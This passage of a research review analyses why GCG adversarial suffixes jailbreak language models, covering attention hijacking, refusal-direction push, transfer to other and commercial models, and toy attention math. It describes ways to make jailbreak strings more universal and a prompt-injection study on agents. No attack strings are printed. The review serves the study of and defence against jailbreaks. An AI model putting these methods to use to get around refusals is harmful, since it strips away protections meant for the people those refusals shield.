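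They then ranked the strings by hijacking strength and by universality and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. Strength in the first and last layers had no relation to universality. The correlation was highest in layers 18 to 21 and was 0.55 in layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 strings, the correlation reached 0.62 in layer 21 (interval 0.46 to 0.74).

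The intervals may be somewhat too narrow because strings from different rounds of the same search resemble each other and are not fully independent. Choosing the best layer after looking at all of them also tends to raise the correlation. Neither problem is likely to account for the result, because neighbouring layers and a separate set of 20 requests gave similar correlations.

A more serious concern is that successful attacks might simply have higher dominance scores. A universal string succeeds more often, so its average would be higher even if it hijacked no more strongly than other strings on any given request. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the analysis using only attempts that ended in a refusal, and more universal strings still had higher scores. Strong hijacking therefore seems to be a property of the string itself, present even on requests where the string fails.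 The trend also appeared when they measured strength on a single random request.

### Rewarding hijacking during the search

The correlation alone can't show that hijacking makes strings universal, because some other property might produce both. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues added a reward for attention from the template tokens to the string, while still fitting each string to one request. They did three runs for each of ten requests and compared the average universality of the resulting strings with that of ordinary GCG strings.

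| Model | Ordinary GCG | GCG with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% ± 2.1 | 20.9% ± 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% ± 0.5 | 9.5% ± 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% ± 3.1 | 38.6% ± 2.8 |

The gains on Gemma and Llama are large compared with the margins of error. The gain on Qwen is about as large as its margin, so it is weak evidence. Qwen's ordinary strings were already universal, which may have left less room for improvement.

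This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the search and got more universal strings. But the reward acted on attention weights in most of the model's layers, so it didn't isolate the dominance score in layer 20. The reward might also have helped for an unrelated reason, such as steering the search away from strings that depend on the wording of one request. Rewarding attention to some other group of tokens would have been a useful control.

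In a variant of the experiment, the search started from a handwritten instruction to comply and used no reward. In most cases, this raised universality about as much as the rewarded search did. On Gemma-2-2B, the resulting strings hijacked more strongly than ordinary GCG strings but less strongly than those from the rewarded search. More hijacking again went with more universality, but the size of the gain did not depend on hijacking strength alone. The content of the starting instruction may have contributed.

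### Whether the two accounts describe one thing

In both accounts, the string largely determines the state from which the model begins its reply, and the request has little influence on it. Zhao and colleagues measure this in the last hidden state, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measure it in the attention outputs that help build that state, so a string with a high dominance score in the later layers would probably also correlate highly with the final vector.

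They differ in what they say about content, which hijacking strength ignores and the feature account tries to identify.

In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that dominating a model's attention can make an attack work on almost any question, even when the attack produces a refusal, the opposite of a jailbreak. They altered images so that models which accept both images and text would give one fixed reply to any question. In InternVL-2.5-8B, images that worked on a new question kept most of the attention on themselves, and this pattern broke down in failed cases. When the researchers left out the part of their method that controls attention, success on unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14.0%, while success on the original question stayed at 100%. The fixed reply in this test was "Sorry, I cannot assist with it."

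The attention term helped much less when Wang and colleagues optimized text instead of images, raising success on unrelated inputs from 91.0% with an ordinary attack to 98.0%. A fixed reply can also ignore the question, whereas a successful jailbreak has to answer the request.

Orgad and colleagues saw a failure of this kind in 2026. For each of three models, they fitted one GCG string to 25 requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average harm score was 0.286 on those requests and 0.281 on others, so the string worked almost as well on new requests. On Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, the string made the models comply, but they wrote about unrelated topics such as Marvel characters or fitness tips, and the scores were only 0.049 and 0.026. Orgad and colleagues didn't measure attention, but the Qwen replies look as if the string overrode the request's topic along with the refusal.

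A result from Ben-Tov and colleagues connects the two accounts more directly. They also measured each string's contribution along a single fixed direction, the average difference between the attention outputs of successful and failed attacks. This measure correlated with universality about as well as the original one. If one direction works for many strings, universal strings probably add a common component to the attention outputs, which could be the feature that Zhao and colleagues describe. The evidence is limited because the researchers derived the direction from successful attacks, so it was bound to track success to some degree. Nobody has identified what the direction represents.

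Computing dominance scores for the Poem and Structure suffixes on Llama-2-7B would help to separate these explanations. If only the Structure suffix hijacks attention on harmful requests, the strength of its hold on attention may be enough to explain why only that suffix works. If both do, the difference must come from what they add to the model's activations.

### What a correlation of 0.55 leaves open

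A correlation of 0.55 means that hijacking strength accounts for about 30% (0.55 squared) of the variation in how the strings rank on universality. If the two measures follow a roughly normal joint distribution, the stronger hijacker in a random pair of strings would also be the more universal one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Random measurement error probably explains little of the remaining 70%, since universality is measured over hundreds of requests and even a single request gives a usable estimate of hijacking strength. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the most universal strings consistently had exceptionally high hijacking strength. This would fit a mechanism that is necessary but not sufficient for high universality.

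A string might hijack strongly and still fail because what it adds to the activations is irrelevant to refusal, or because it also drowns out the topic. Among the string properties in Ball and colleagues' regressions, the best predictor was how far a string pushed activations away from refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the specific directions to later work. A study that measured both hijacking strength and the push away from refusal for the same strings could show how much each contributes.

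In 2026, Scherbakov and colleagues came closest to testing the role of content. They found that their GCG strings moved activations towards unsafe concepts, but they didn't compare strings of high and low universality, so every working string may cause this shift.

### The older claim about images

Zhao and colleagues took their idea from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). An adversarial example is an input, here an image, changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these changes exploit patterns that humans can't see but that really do predict the label. Before that, researchers had tended to see adversarial examples as oddities of high-dimensional spaces or limited training data.

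They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. For two classes, with labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

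Suppose a feature has the value +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a tiny change can flip its value on any image, the second average is −1, and the feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training still rewards a classifier for using it.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist by altering the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For instance, they changed a picture of a dog slightly until a classifier labelled it a cat, then filed it under "cat". The new training set looked mislabelled to a person. Yet a new classifier trained on it correctly identified 63.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a harder version, each class always received the label of one particular other class, so learning from the visible content would lead to consistently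 wrong answers. The new classifier still reached 43.7%. It could only have learned this from the tiny changes, which must contain patterns that also occur in normal images.

The fine-tuning experiment by Zhao and colleagues has a similar design, in that models learned from data that adversarial suffixes had helped to produce, but its result is weaker. The fine-tuned language models became unsafe, which shows only that the data weakened refusal, whereas the new image classifiers became good at the original task, which shows that the changes carried real information about it. Numbered points are also easy for any reader to see, so they are closer to what Ilyas and colleagues call a robust feature. Zhao and colleagues say that they concentrated on features people can identify and that others may exist.

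*FlipJev* (2026) describes strings that seem more like the non-robust kind. It tested a model that makes decisions about documents, such as yes or no, and searched for strings that would reverse them. Across nine datasets, the strings reversed 43% of decisions on 264 documents not used in the search, while a neutral note reversed none. The strings are short and contain recognisable words, but none is a command. Every altered version reversed at most 4% of the decisions, so a string can be universal across inputs and still depend on particular words in a particular order. The task involves no refusal, so chat models may behave differently.

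Research on images has also qualified the original claim. Ilyas and colleagues themselves note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights, and separates them from examples that use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) favours a third explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another.

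The training method may also affect whether a model relies on non-robust features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that these features are useful only in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, so if that argument is right, the comparison with images is less apt. But safety training often pairs requests with the right kind of reply, so it could teach a model to rely on such features.

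Universality within one model isn't enough to classify universal strings as features and single-request strings as bugs, because a string could exploit a blind spot in that model's weights on every request. If the same string also works on a model with different weights, a shared feature becomes the more likely explanation.

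## Why some strings work on other models

A string found by a search on one model transfers if it also works on another model whose weights the search never used. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that GCG strings transfer surprisingly well. They fitted two strings to the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third to Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open chat models. They then tested the strings on commercial models with 388 harmful requests that the search had not used.

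| Commercial model | Request alone | Best single string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is generous because it counts a request as answered if any one of the strings worked. For PaLM-2, an attempt also counted if any of eight replies was harmful. But even single strings worked for about a third or more of the requests on four of the five models.

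### How general the transfer is

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the searches on the same open models and tested the strings on 13 open chat models. They measured how much a string raised the rate of harmful replies.

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average rise was zero. Their developers used preference optimization, which trains a model towards replies that people or another model rate more highly. Strings transferred better to models trained only to imitate example replies, such as Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B.

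Strings did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat, but many of them barely worked on the model they were optimized on. Strings optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of 4 percentage points, and two of the three strings optimized on both sizes produced no harmful replies on either. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, so the poor transfer is partly due to searches that didn't find effective strings. The Vicuna strings are better evidence that transfer can fail, because searches on Vicuna quickly found strings that worked on Vicuna but not on Llama-2.

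The two sets of results don't contradict each other. Meade and colleagues also found transfer to GPT-3.5, though little to GPT-4, and with the original method they came close to most of the 2023 figures they tried to reproduce. For their main results, they judged responses with a classifier instead of checking for refusal phrases, chose a more varied set of requests, and included target models with more thorough safety training. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), makes the milder claim that strings are "not consistently transferable", which fits the evidence from both groups.

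Preference optimization probably doesn't fully explain why some models resist. GPT-3.5 had it and was still vulnerable, while OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted some strings without it. The two groups of models also differ in the amount of safety training they received. Saferpaca-7B, for example, was trained on only 2,000 safety examples.

### Later tests

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, optimized GCG strings on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on six other models, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. They counted replies without refusal phrases and had GPT-3.5 rate the replies' harmfulness from 1 to 5.

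| Target model | Replies without refusal phrases | Average harm grade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4% | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 1.05 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 3.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 3.24 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 1.80 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 1.53 |

The result for o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, overstates how harmful its replies were. If every refusal received a grade of 1, the remaining 43.3% of replies averaged only about 2.2, so many of them contained little harm. The figures for Vicuna and Mistral are also somewhat inflated, because both models answer some harmful requests even without a string.

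The best evidence on commercial models from 2025 comes from prompt injection, a different kind of attack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) placed GCG tokens around an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the hidden instruction. Attacks optimized on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded about 25 to 36% of the time within the Qwen family. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

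An agent that follows a hidden instruction hasn't necessarily overcome a refusal, so these rates may not carry over to harmful requests. But they are consistent with the low success of a direct GCG search on GPT-OSS-20B. The high transfer rates of 2023 seem mostly limited to older models and models with light safety training. The most detailed study of why strings transfer at all uses small open models.

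### Three measures of requests and strings

Ball and colleagues fitted GCG strings to 100 harmful requests on each of four models: Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B. They ran each search from 100 random starting conditions, which gave 10,000 strings per model. They then tried each string on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. A Llama-3-70B judge classified the replies, and a person who checked 2,000 of them agreed with it 98.65% of the time.

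Most of this work concerns transfer between requests within one model. Ball and colleagues treat transfer between requests and transfer between models as related problems and use the same three measures for both. All three come from the activation at the end of the prompt, in the layer that gives the most effective refusal direction. If $a$ is the activation for the request alone, $a'$ is the activation with the string, and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the measures are

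$$\text{connectivity} = a \cdot \hat r \qquad \text{push} = a \cdot \hat r - a' \cdot \hat r \qquad \text{shift} = \big\lVert (a' - a) - \big((a' - a)\cdot \hat r\big)\,\hat r \big\rVert$$

Refusal connectivity is the strength of the refusal signal before anyone adds a string. Suffix push is how far the string lowers that signal. Orthogonal shift is how much change the string causes in all other directions.

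In the earlier two-coordinate example, where $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8), the harmful request with activation (4, 7) has a refusal connectivity of 8. A string changes the activation to (4, 2), whose projection is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, so the push is 8 − 4 = 4. The change (0, −5) has length 5. Since 4 of that lies along the refusal direction, the orthogonal shift is √(25 − 16) = 3.

Ball and colleagues first compared the three most successful strings on each model with the three least successful. The successful strings greatly reduced the similarity between the activations and the refusal direction, while the unsuccessful ones hardly changed it. This extends the result on Qwen 1.8B, which came from a single string, to many strings and four more models.

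### What predicts success within one model

Ball and colleagues compared the measures using logistic regression, which estimates how each measure changes the odds that a string works on a request. They adjusted for differences in how easy the requests are and how strong the strings are. The coefficients below come from a regression that includes all three measures.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
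|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A coefficient of 3.05 means that raising the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 1% chance of success to about 18%. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same increase multiplies the odds by only 2.9, which would raise a 1% chance to about 3%.

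Push is the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity matters more. Refusal connectivity also varies more across requests on Vicuna than on the other models. Orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, which is positive on two models and negative on the other two. When considered alone, it was associated with more success on all four, probably because strings that change the activation a lot tend to change it in every direction.

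When refusal connectivity was the only measure in the regression, it was a significant predictor only on Vicuna, but when push was included, it was significant on three models. This may be because connectivity minus push is, by definition, the refusal signal that remains after the string is added, so two requests with the same push can end up with different signals. For example, a push of 4 reduces a signal of 8 to 4 and a signal of 5 to 1, and the second request is presumably easier to jailbreak. The regression may largely reflect that models tend to comply when little refusal signal remains.

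A large push may predict compliance without causing it. The activation at the end of the prompt, like the last hidden state in Zhao and colleagues' correlations, may partly reflect the outcome, so a model that is about to comply for any reason will tend to show a large push. Yu and colleagues' restoration experiments make it likely that the refusal signal plays a causal role, but the regression alone could not establish this.

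Similarity of meaning between requests mattered much less. Ball and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair of requests with the model's own activations and with a separate sentence-embedding model. On all four models, a string fitted to one request worked slightly more often on requests that were more similar to it. But similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success when measured with the model's own activations, and less than 1% when measured with the separate model.

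The three measures and their interactions explained between 50 and 69% of the variation on Qwen, Vicuna and Llama-2, but only 19% on Llama-3.2-1B. Allowing for differences between individual requests and strings raised this to 66%. Other properties of the requests and strings therefore matter a great deal on Llama-3.2-1B. Attention hijacking, which Ball and colleagues did not measure, is one candidate.

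### From Llama to Qwen and back

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between one pair of models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, with 9,900 combinations of string and request in each direction. Strings from Llama worked better on Qwen than strings from Qwen did on Llama.

For transfer from Llama to Qwen, the coefficients were 1.34 for push, −1.26 for refusal connectivity and 0.53 for orthogonal shift, all significant and similar to those within Qwen. From Qwen to Llama, no measure had a significant effect, but so few attacks succeeded that the test could have missed even a strong one. The evidence that push matters for transfer between models therefore comes only from Llama-to-Qwen transfer, and both models are small.

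The paper notes that Llama is the more strongly aligned of the two models, which could mean that harder searches produce better strings. A simpler explanation is that Qwen is easier to jailbreak. Strings fitted to Qwen also generalize more easily across requests on their own model than strings fitted to Llama do. Researchers would need to test strings from several source models on the same target to tell the two explanations apart. If Llama's strings worked better on Qwen than strings from an equally distant but weakly aligned model, the source would matter as well as the target.

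A regression with a single push term also doesn't show whether a strong push on the source model goes with a strong push on the target. An attacker or defender who cannot see inside the target can measure the push only on the source, so they would need to know this to predict transfer in advance.

### Changing the search to test the measures

If push makes strings work on more requests, rewarding it during the search should produce better strings. Ball and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with 20 requests that the model refuses without a string. They added push to GCG's loss at six weights. At the best weight, the share of successful combinations rose from 1.38% (552 of 40,000) to 2.14% (855 of 40,000). At the two highest weights, the share fell below the original level.

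Rewarding orthogonal shift raised success from 1.45% to at most 2.65%, which is a rise from 29 to 53 successes in only 2,000 combinations. A few strong strings could account for much of that difference. In both tests, choosing the best of six weights after seeing the results makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would in a new experiment.

These gains are large as ratios but tiny in absolute terms. They support the claim that push contributes to success, but a string with a strong push on Llama-3.2-1B evidently still fails nearly all the time. The tests also stayed within one model, so they don't directly measure transfer to another.

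Rephrasing the requests also had a weak effect. Ball and colleagues had Vicuna write ten rephrasings of each request and compared changes in refusal connectivity with changes in attack success. Rephrasings with a stronger refusal signal were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2-1B.

### Four explanations of transfer

Push describes what a transferred string does to the target's refusal signal, but it doesn't explain why a search on one model finds a string that lowers the signal in another. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which make different predictions:

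| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Shared representations | Models with more similar activations share more strings, and changing the similarity changes the transfer |
| Intent perception | A string that fails on the target has less influence there on how the model reads the purpose of the request |
| Common training data | Transfer follows overlap in training data, even between unrelated architectures |
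| Shared tokenizer or lineage | Transfer is strong within a family of models and weak between models that split text into different tokens |

The explanations overlap. Common training data could produce shared representations, and models in the same family usually share both a tokenizer and most of their data. An experiment that changes one factor at a time is therefore stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models.

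### Shared representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether models with similar activations are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, in a paper first titled *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* and later *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. The idea resembles Ilyas and colleagues' claim about images, that different models learn the same features and so have the same weaknesses.

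They compared 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Because models differ in the size of their activations, one can't compare the vectors directly. Angell and colleagues instead ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and listed, for every prompt, the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their lists:

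$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of all neighbouring pairs in the two models. Suppose each prompt has three neighbours, and one model places a recipe for bread closest to recipes for cake, pizza and soup, while another places it closest to the cake and pizza recipes and a question about yeast. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the overlap for that prompt is 0.5. The measure uses only harmless prompts, so two models don't score high merely because they refuse the same things.

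Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies, few of which resemble GCG, to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and defined the prompt's strength as the average StrongREJECT score. They then measured how well strength on one model predicted success on another. Prediction was always good between highly similar models and ranged from poor to good between less similar ones. High similarity thus seems sufficient for sharing jailbreaks but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

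### Making two models more alike

Similar models often belong to the same family, so the correlation doesn't show whether strings transfer because of similar representations or shared lineage. Angell and colleagues therefore changed how similar the models were by training a student model from one family to imitate a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. To keep the student safe, they also trained it on its own earlier refusals of harmful requests. They never used the teacher's replies to harmful requests.

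Training Qwen2.5-14B as a student of Gemma-2-27B raised the similarity between the two models from 0.28 to 0.42. In two other student-teacher pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. In all three pairs, GCG strings optimized on the trained student also transferred better to the teacher than strings optimized on the original student.

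This is the best evidence for the shared-representation account, because the researchers changed the similarity, and transfer changed with it. But imitation also teaches the student to write like the teacher. In the GCG test, the target reply was a harmful answer that the student wrote with its refusal direction removed. After training, that answer would sound more like the teacher, so a string that made it likely on the student might also make it likely on the teacher because of its style. Using the same target replies before and after training would rule this out.

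### Pushing two models apart

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite change on GCG strings. They first compared how similar pairs of models were with how often GCG strings transferred between them. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to each other and ranges from 0 to 1. Within model families, strings transferred more often between more similar models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, and three other measures of similarity also gave negative correlations, from −0.30 to −0.69.

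If shared representations explain transfer, the correlation should be positive, so a negative one is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that shared geometry underlies transfer. Differences in robustness between target models could explain part of the result. A robust model resists strings from every source model, even similar ones, which lowers the raw success rate. If the most robust models in the 2026 comparison also resembled models from other families, the correlation would turn negative even if similarity helped transfer. Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing jailbreaks on the same target.

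Wertheizer and colleagues then trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters so that their activations on harmful prompts became less like those of another, fixed model. The success rate of transferred GCG strings fell from 36% to 1.1% on Mistral-7B and ended at 1.1% or lower on the other four. The training used 30 harmful prompts and no attack strings.

The result fits the account, but other explanations are possible. The training also rewarded alignment with the refusal direction, which should make a model refuse more regardless of how similar it is to other models. Pushing the activations apart by itself brought attack success close to zero, but at that strength it also damaged ordinary replies, and the same damage would keep the model from giving useful answers to harmful requests.

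GCG attacks fitted directly to the retrained models also became less successful, which suggests that the models became more robust in general. If the training had only removed what the target shared with the source, a new search on the target should have worked about as well as before. A useful control would be to retrain a model, with the same refusal reward, to resemble a third, unrelated model more closely.

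### How the target reads the request's intent

Lin and colleagues explain why some strings fail to transfer by what they call intent perception. They added the words "This intent is" to a prompt, then removed the prompt's tokens one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's prediction for the next word. They treated the size of the change as the token's perceived importance and scaled the values for each prompt to add up to 1.

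Their main example is a request to build a bomb. Without a string, "build" and "bomb" had shares of 0.21 and 0.37 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, more than the other words. On the base model, which had no safety training, the shares were almost equal, so the emphasis on these words seems to come from safety training. The table shows what happened when they added a GCG string fitted to the 7B chat model:

| Part of the prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat (source) | Llama-2-13B-Chat (target) |
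|---|---|---|
| "build" | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| "bomb" | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Other words of the request | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| GCG string | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the string diverts the source model from the words that reveal harmful intent, and that the target can focus on those words again. The figures support only part of this conclusion. The string does lose much of its influence on the target, but "bomb" has no larger share there than a neutral word such as "how", which has 0.14. The target refuses without giving the harmful words special weight by this measure, so renewed emphasis on them can't explain the refusal. The rise in the request's total share, from 0.37 to 0.65, would explain it better.

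They suggest that the string loses influence because the search overfits it to the source model's weights. Two results fit this idea. When they swapped the two halves of the string, its share on the source fell from 0.63 to 0.40, so its effect depends on the precise order of its tokens. In Zou and colleagues' searches, transfer to commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models kept improving slowly.

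The overfitting account predicts that attacks with less concentrated influence should transfer better, and Lin and colleagues tested this too. To spread importance across a request's own words, they replaced some of them with similar ones instead of adding a string. The difference in token importance between the source and target models was then about a seventh as large as with GCG, and the attacks worked on more models. This is only indirect evidence about strings, because rewording a request can make any model less likely to treat it as harmful.

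Perceived importance measures how much a token matters for the model's description of the intent, which may not be what decides refusal. Measuring dominance scores and suffix push on the target would connect this account to the mechanisms found within single models. If overfitting explains failed transfer, a failed string should have a lower dominance score at the target's template tokens than at the source's. If the score stays high and only the push disappears, the string still dominates attention, but what it adds doesn't shift the target's activations along its refusal direction.

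### Training data, tokenizers and lineage

Zou and colleagues offered a different reason why their attacks worked on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, and research on images had already shown that attacks transfer well between a model and its imitation. Zou and colleagues proposed building imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks would transfer better to those models. Angell and colleagues ran a similar experiment with imitations of open models, and their result agrees with the prediction that imitation improves transfer.

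However, Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat from strings optimized on 20 sources, including a model trained on conversations that contained Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies. That model started from the same base model, Llama-2-7B, and refused harmful requests almost as reliably as Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG quickly found strings that worked on it. Training on a model's replies may increase transfer to that model but still leave it rare, especially when the target is robust.

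Overlap in pre-training data is harder to test because developers seldom publish all their training data. Wertheizer and colleagues cite earlier work in which shared training data increased similarity and transfer. In a clean experiment, researchers would train small models from scratch on datasets with a known overlap, using the same architecture, tokenizer and safety training for every model.

A shared tokenizer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a string to transfer. Zou and colleagues' strings worked on models whose vocabularies differed from those of the models used in the search, so the same text was split into different tokens. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat have the same tokenizer, yet strings optimized on the smaller model rarely work on the larger one. A shared tokenizer can still help with the search, because it lets GCG combine the gradients of several models directly.

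Lineage has somewhat better support, both from the strong correlation within families and from a study of fine-tuned models. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a public model, to predict which jailbreak prompts would also work on models fine-tuned from it. On a fine-tuned model left out of the training, the probes were right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer onward. The significance of that accuracy depends on how many of the prompts transferred, since a probe that always gave the more common answer could also score well above 50%.

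Models built from the same base model can respond very differently to the same strings. Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B-Chat both come from Llama-2-13B and have the same size and tokenizer. When Lin and colleagues tested strings optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 92.3% of Vicuna's responses contained no refusal phrases, compared with 1.4% of Llama-2-13B-Chat's. Even after allowing for the requests that Vicuna answers without a string, most of the gap must come from what the developers did after pre-training.

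None of the four explanations covers this gap well, because each concerns what the source and target have in common. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why strings transfer more easily from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-3B than back. Any explanation must also include the target's own robustness. To separate robustness from similarity, researchers could give copies of one base model different amounts and kinds of safety training, fit strings to each copy, and measure each string's push on every copy. If robustness matters most, a heavily trained copy would resist strings from all the others. If similarity matters more, strings would transfer best between copies with the same kind of training, regardless of the amount.

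## Theory and toy models of a few tokens overriding instructions

Experiments on real models show what an adversarial suffix changes, but they don't explain why 20 tokens can outweigh a request and the safety training behind a refusal. Part of the reason is how an attention head combines the tokens it attends to.

### How one attention head divides its output

An attention head computes a score for each token it can attend to. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials to get the weights. Consider a head at a template token, with only a request and a string before it. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector the head copies from it, the output is

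$$o = \frac{\sum_{\text{request}} e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{\text{string}} e^{s_j} v_j}{Z_R + Z_S}$$

where $Z_R$ and $Z_S$ are the sums of the exponentials over the request and over the string. Multiplying and dividing each sum in the numerator by its own total gives

$$o = (1-w)\,o_R + w\,o_S, \qquad w = \frac{Z_S}{Z_R + Z_S}$$

Here $o_R$ is what the head would output if it could attend only to the request, $o_S$ is what it would output if it could attend only to the string, and $w$ is the string's share of the attention. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) used this identity to study prefix tuning, which adapts a model by placing trained vectors ahead of the input in every layer. The identity is exact for any head with softmax attention, so it also holds in real chat models.

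Suppose 15 request tokens each score 2 and 20 string tokens each score 0. Then $Z_R$ is $15e^2$, or about 110.8, and $Z_S$ is 20, so $w$ is about 0.15. The string has more tokens, but the request still supplies 85% of the mixture. If a search raises the scores of three string tokens to 6, $Z_S$ becomes $3e^6 + 17$, or about 1,227, and $w$ rises to about 0.92.

The number of tokens affects $w$ only proportionally, while their scores affect it exponentially. One token with a score of 6 counts as much as about 55 tokens with a score of 2. Lengthening the request or system prompt is therefore a weak defence against a few high-scoring tokens.

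The head's effect on refusal also depends on what the string part adds. If the request part adds 5 along the refusal direction and the string part adds nothing, the head contributes 4.2 to refusal when the string has the lower share of attention and 0.4 when it has the higher share. In this case, taking attention away from the request can only bring the contribution closer to zero. If the string part instead adds −1, the total at the higher share is about −0.5, and the head pushes against refusal.

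When Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled down the largest contributions, most of the attacks failed, even though the request part stayed at $(1-w)\,o_R$ in that layer. Loss of attention alone therefore seems not to have been enough for those attacks to succeed.

### What more heads and layers add

Each head has its own $w$ and its own string part, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. A string can take over a few heads and leave the rest almost untouched.

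Within one head, for a given query, adding the string multiplies the attention weights of all the request's tokens by $1-w$, where $w$ is the string's share of the attention. The ratios between those weights stay the same. If "bomb" had three times the weight of "how" without the string, it still does with it. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved this for prefixes and then worked out what happens in the next layer, where the ratios can change.

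Their calculation becomes simpler for a string at the end of the prompt, because the request's tokens can't attend to it and only the template token's vector changes. Leaving out MLPs, residual connections and normalisation, the new score of request token $j$ in the next layer is

$$s'_j = (1-w)\,s_j + w\,u_j$$

where $s_j$ is its score without the string, and $u_j$ is the score it would have if the template token's vector came entirely from the string. For example, if "bomb" scores 4 and "how" scores 2, "bomb" gets about 7.4 times as much weight. With $w$ = 0.5 and string scores $u$ of 0 for "bomb" and 2 for "how", both words end up with a score of 2 and equal weight.

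A string can therefore change which words of the request matter, even though it can't do so within a single head. This may help explain why "build" and "bomb" lost so much of their perceived importance when Lin and colleagues added a GCG string to a request on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In a real model, the change is probably more gradual because the template token's earlier vector also persists in the residual stream, but MLPs can amplify the change.

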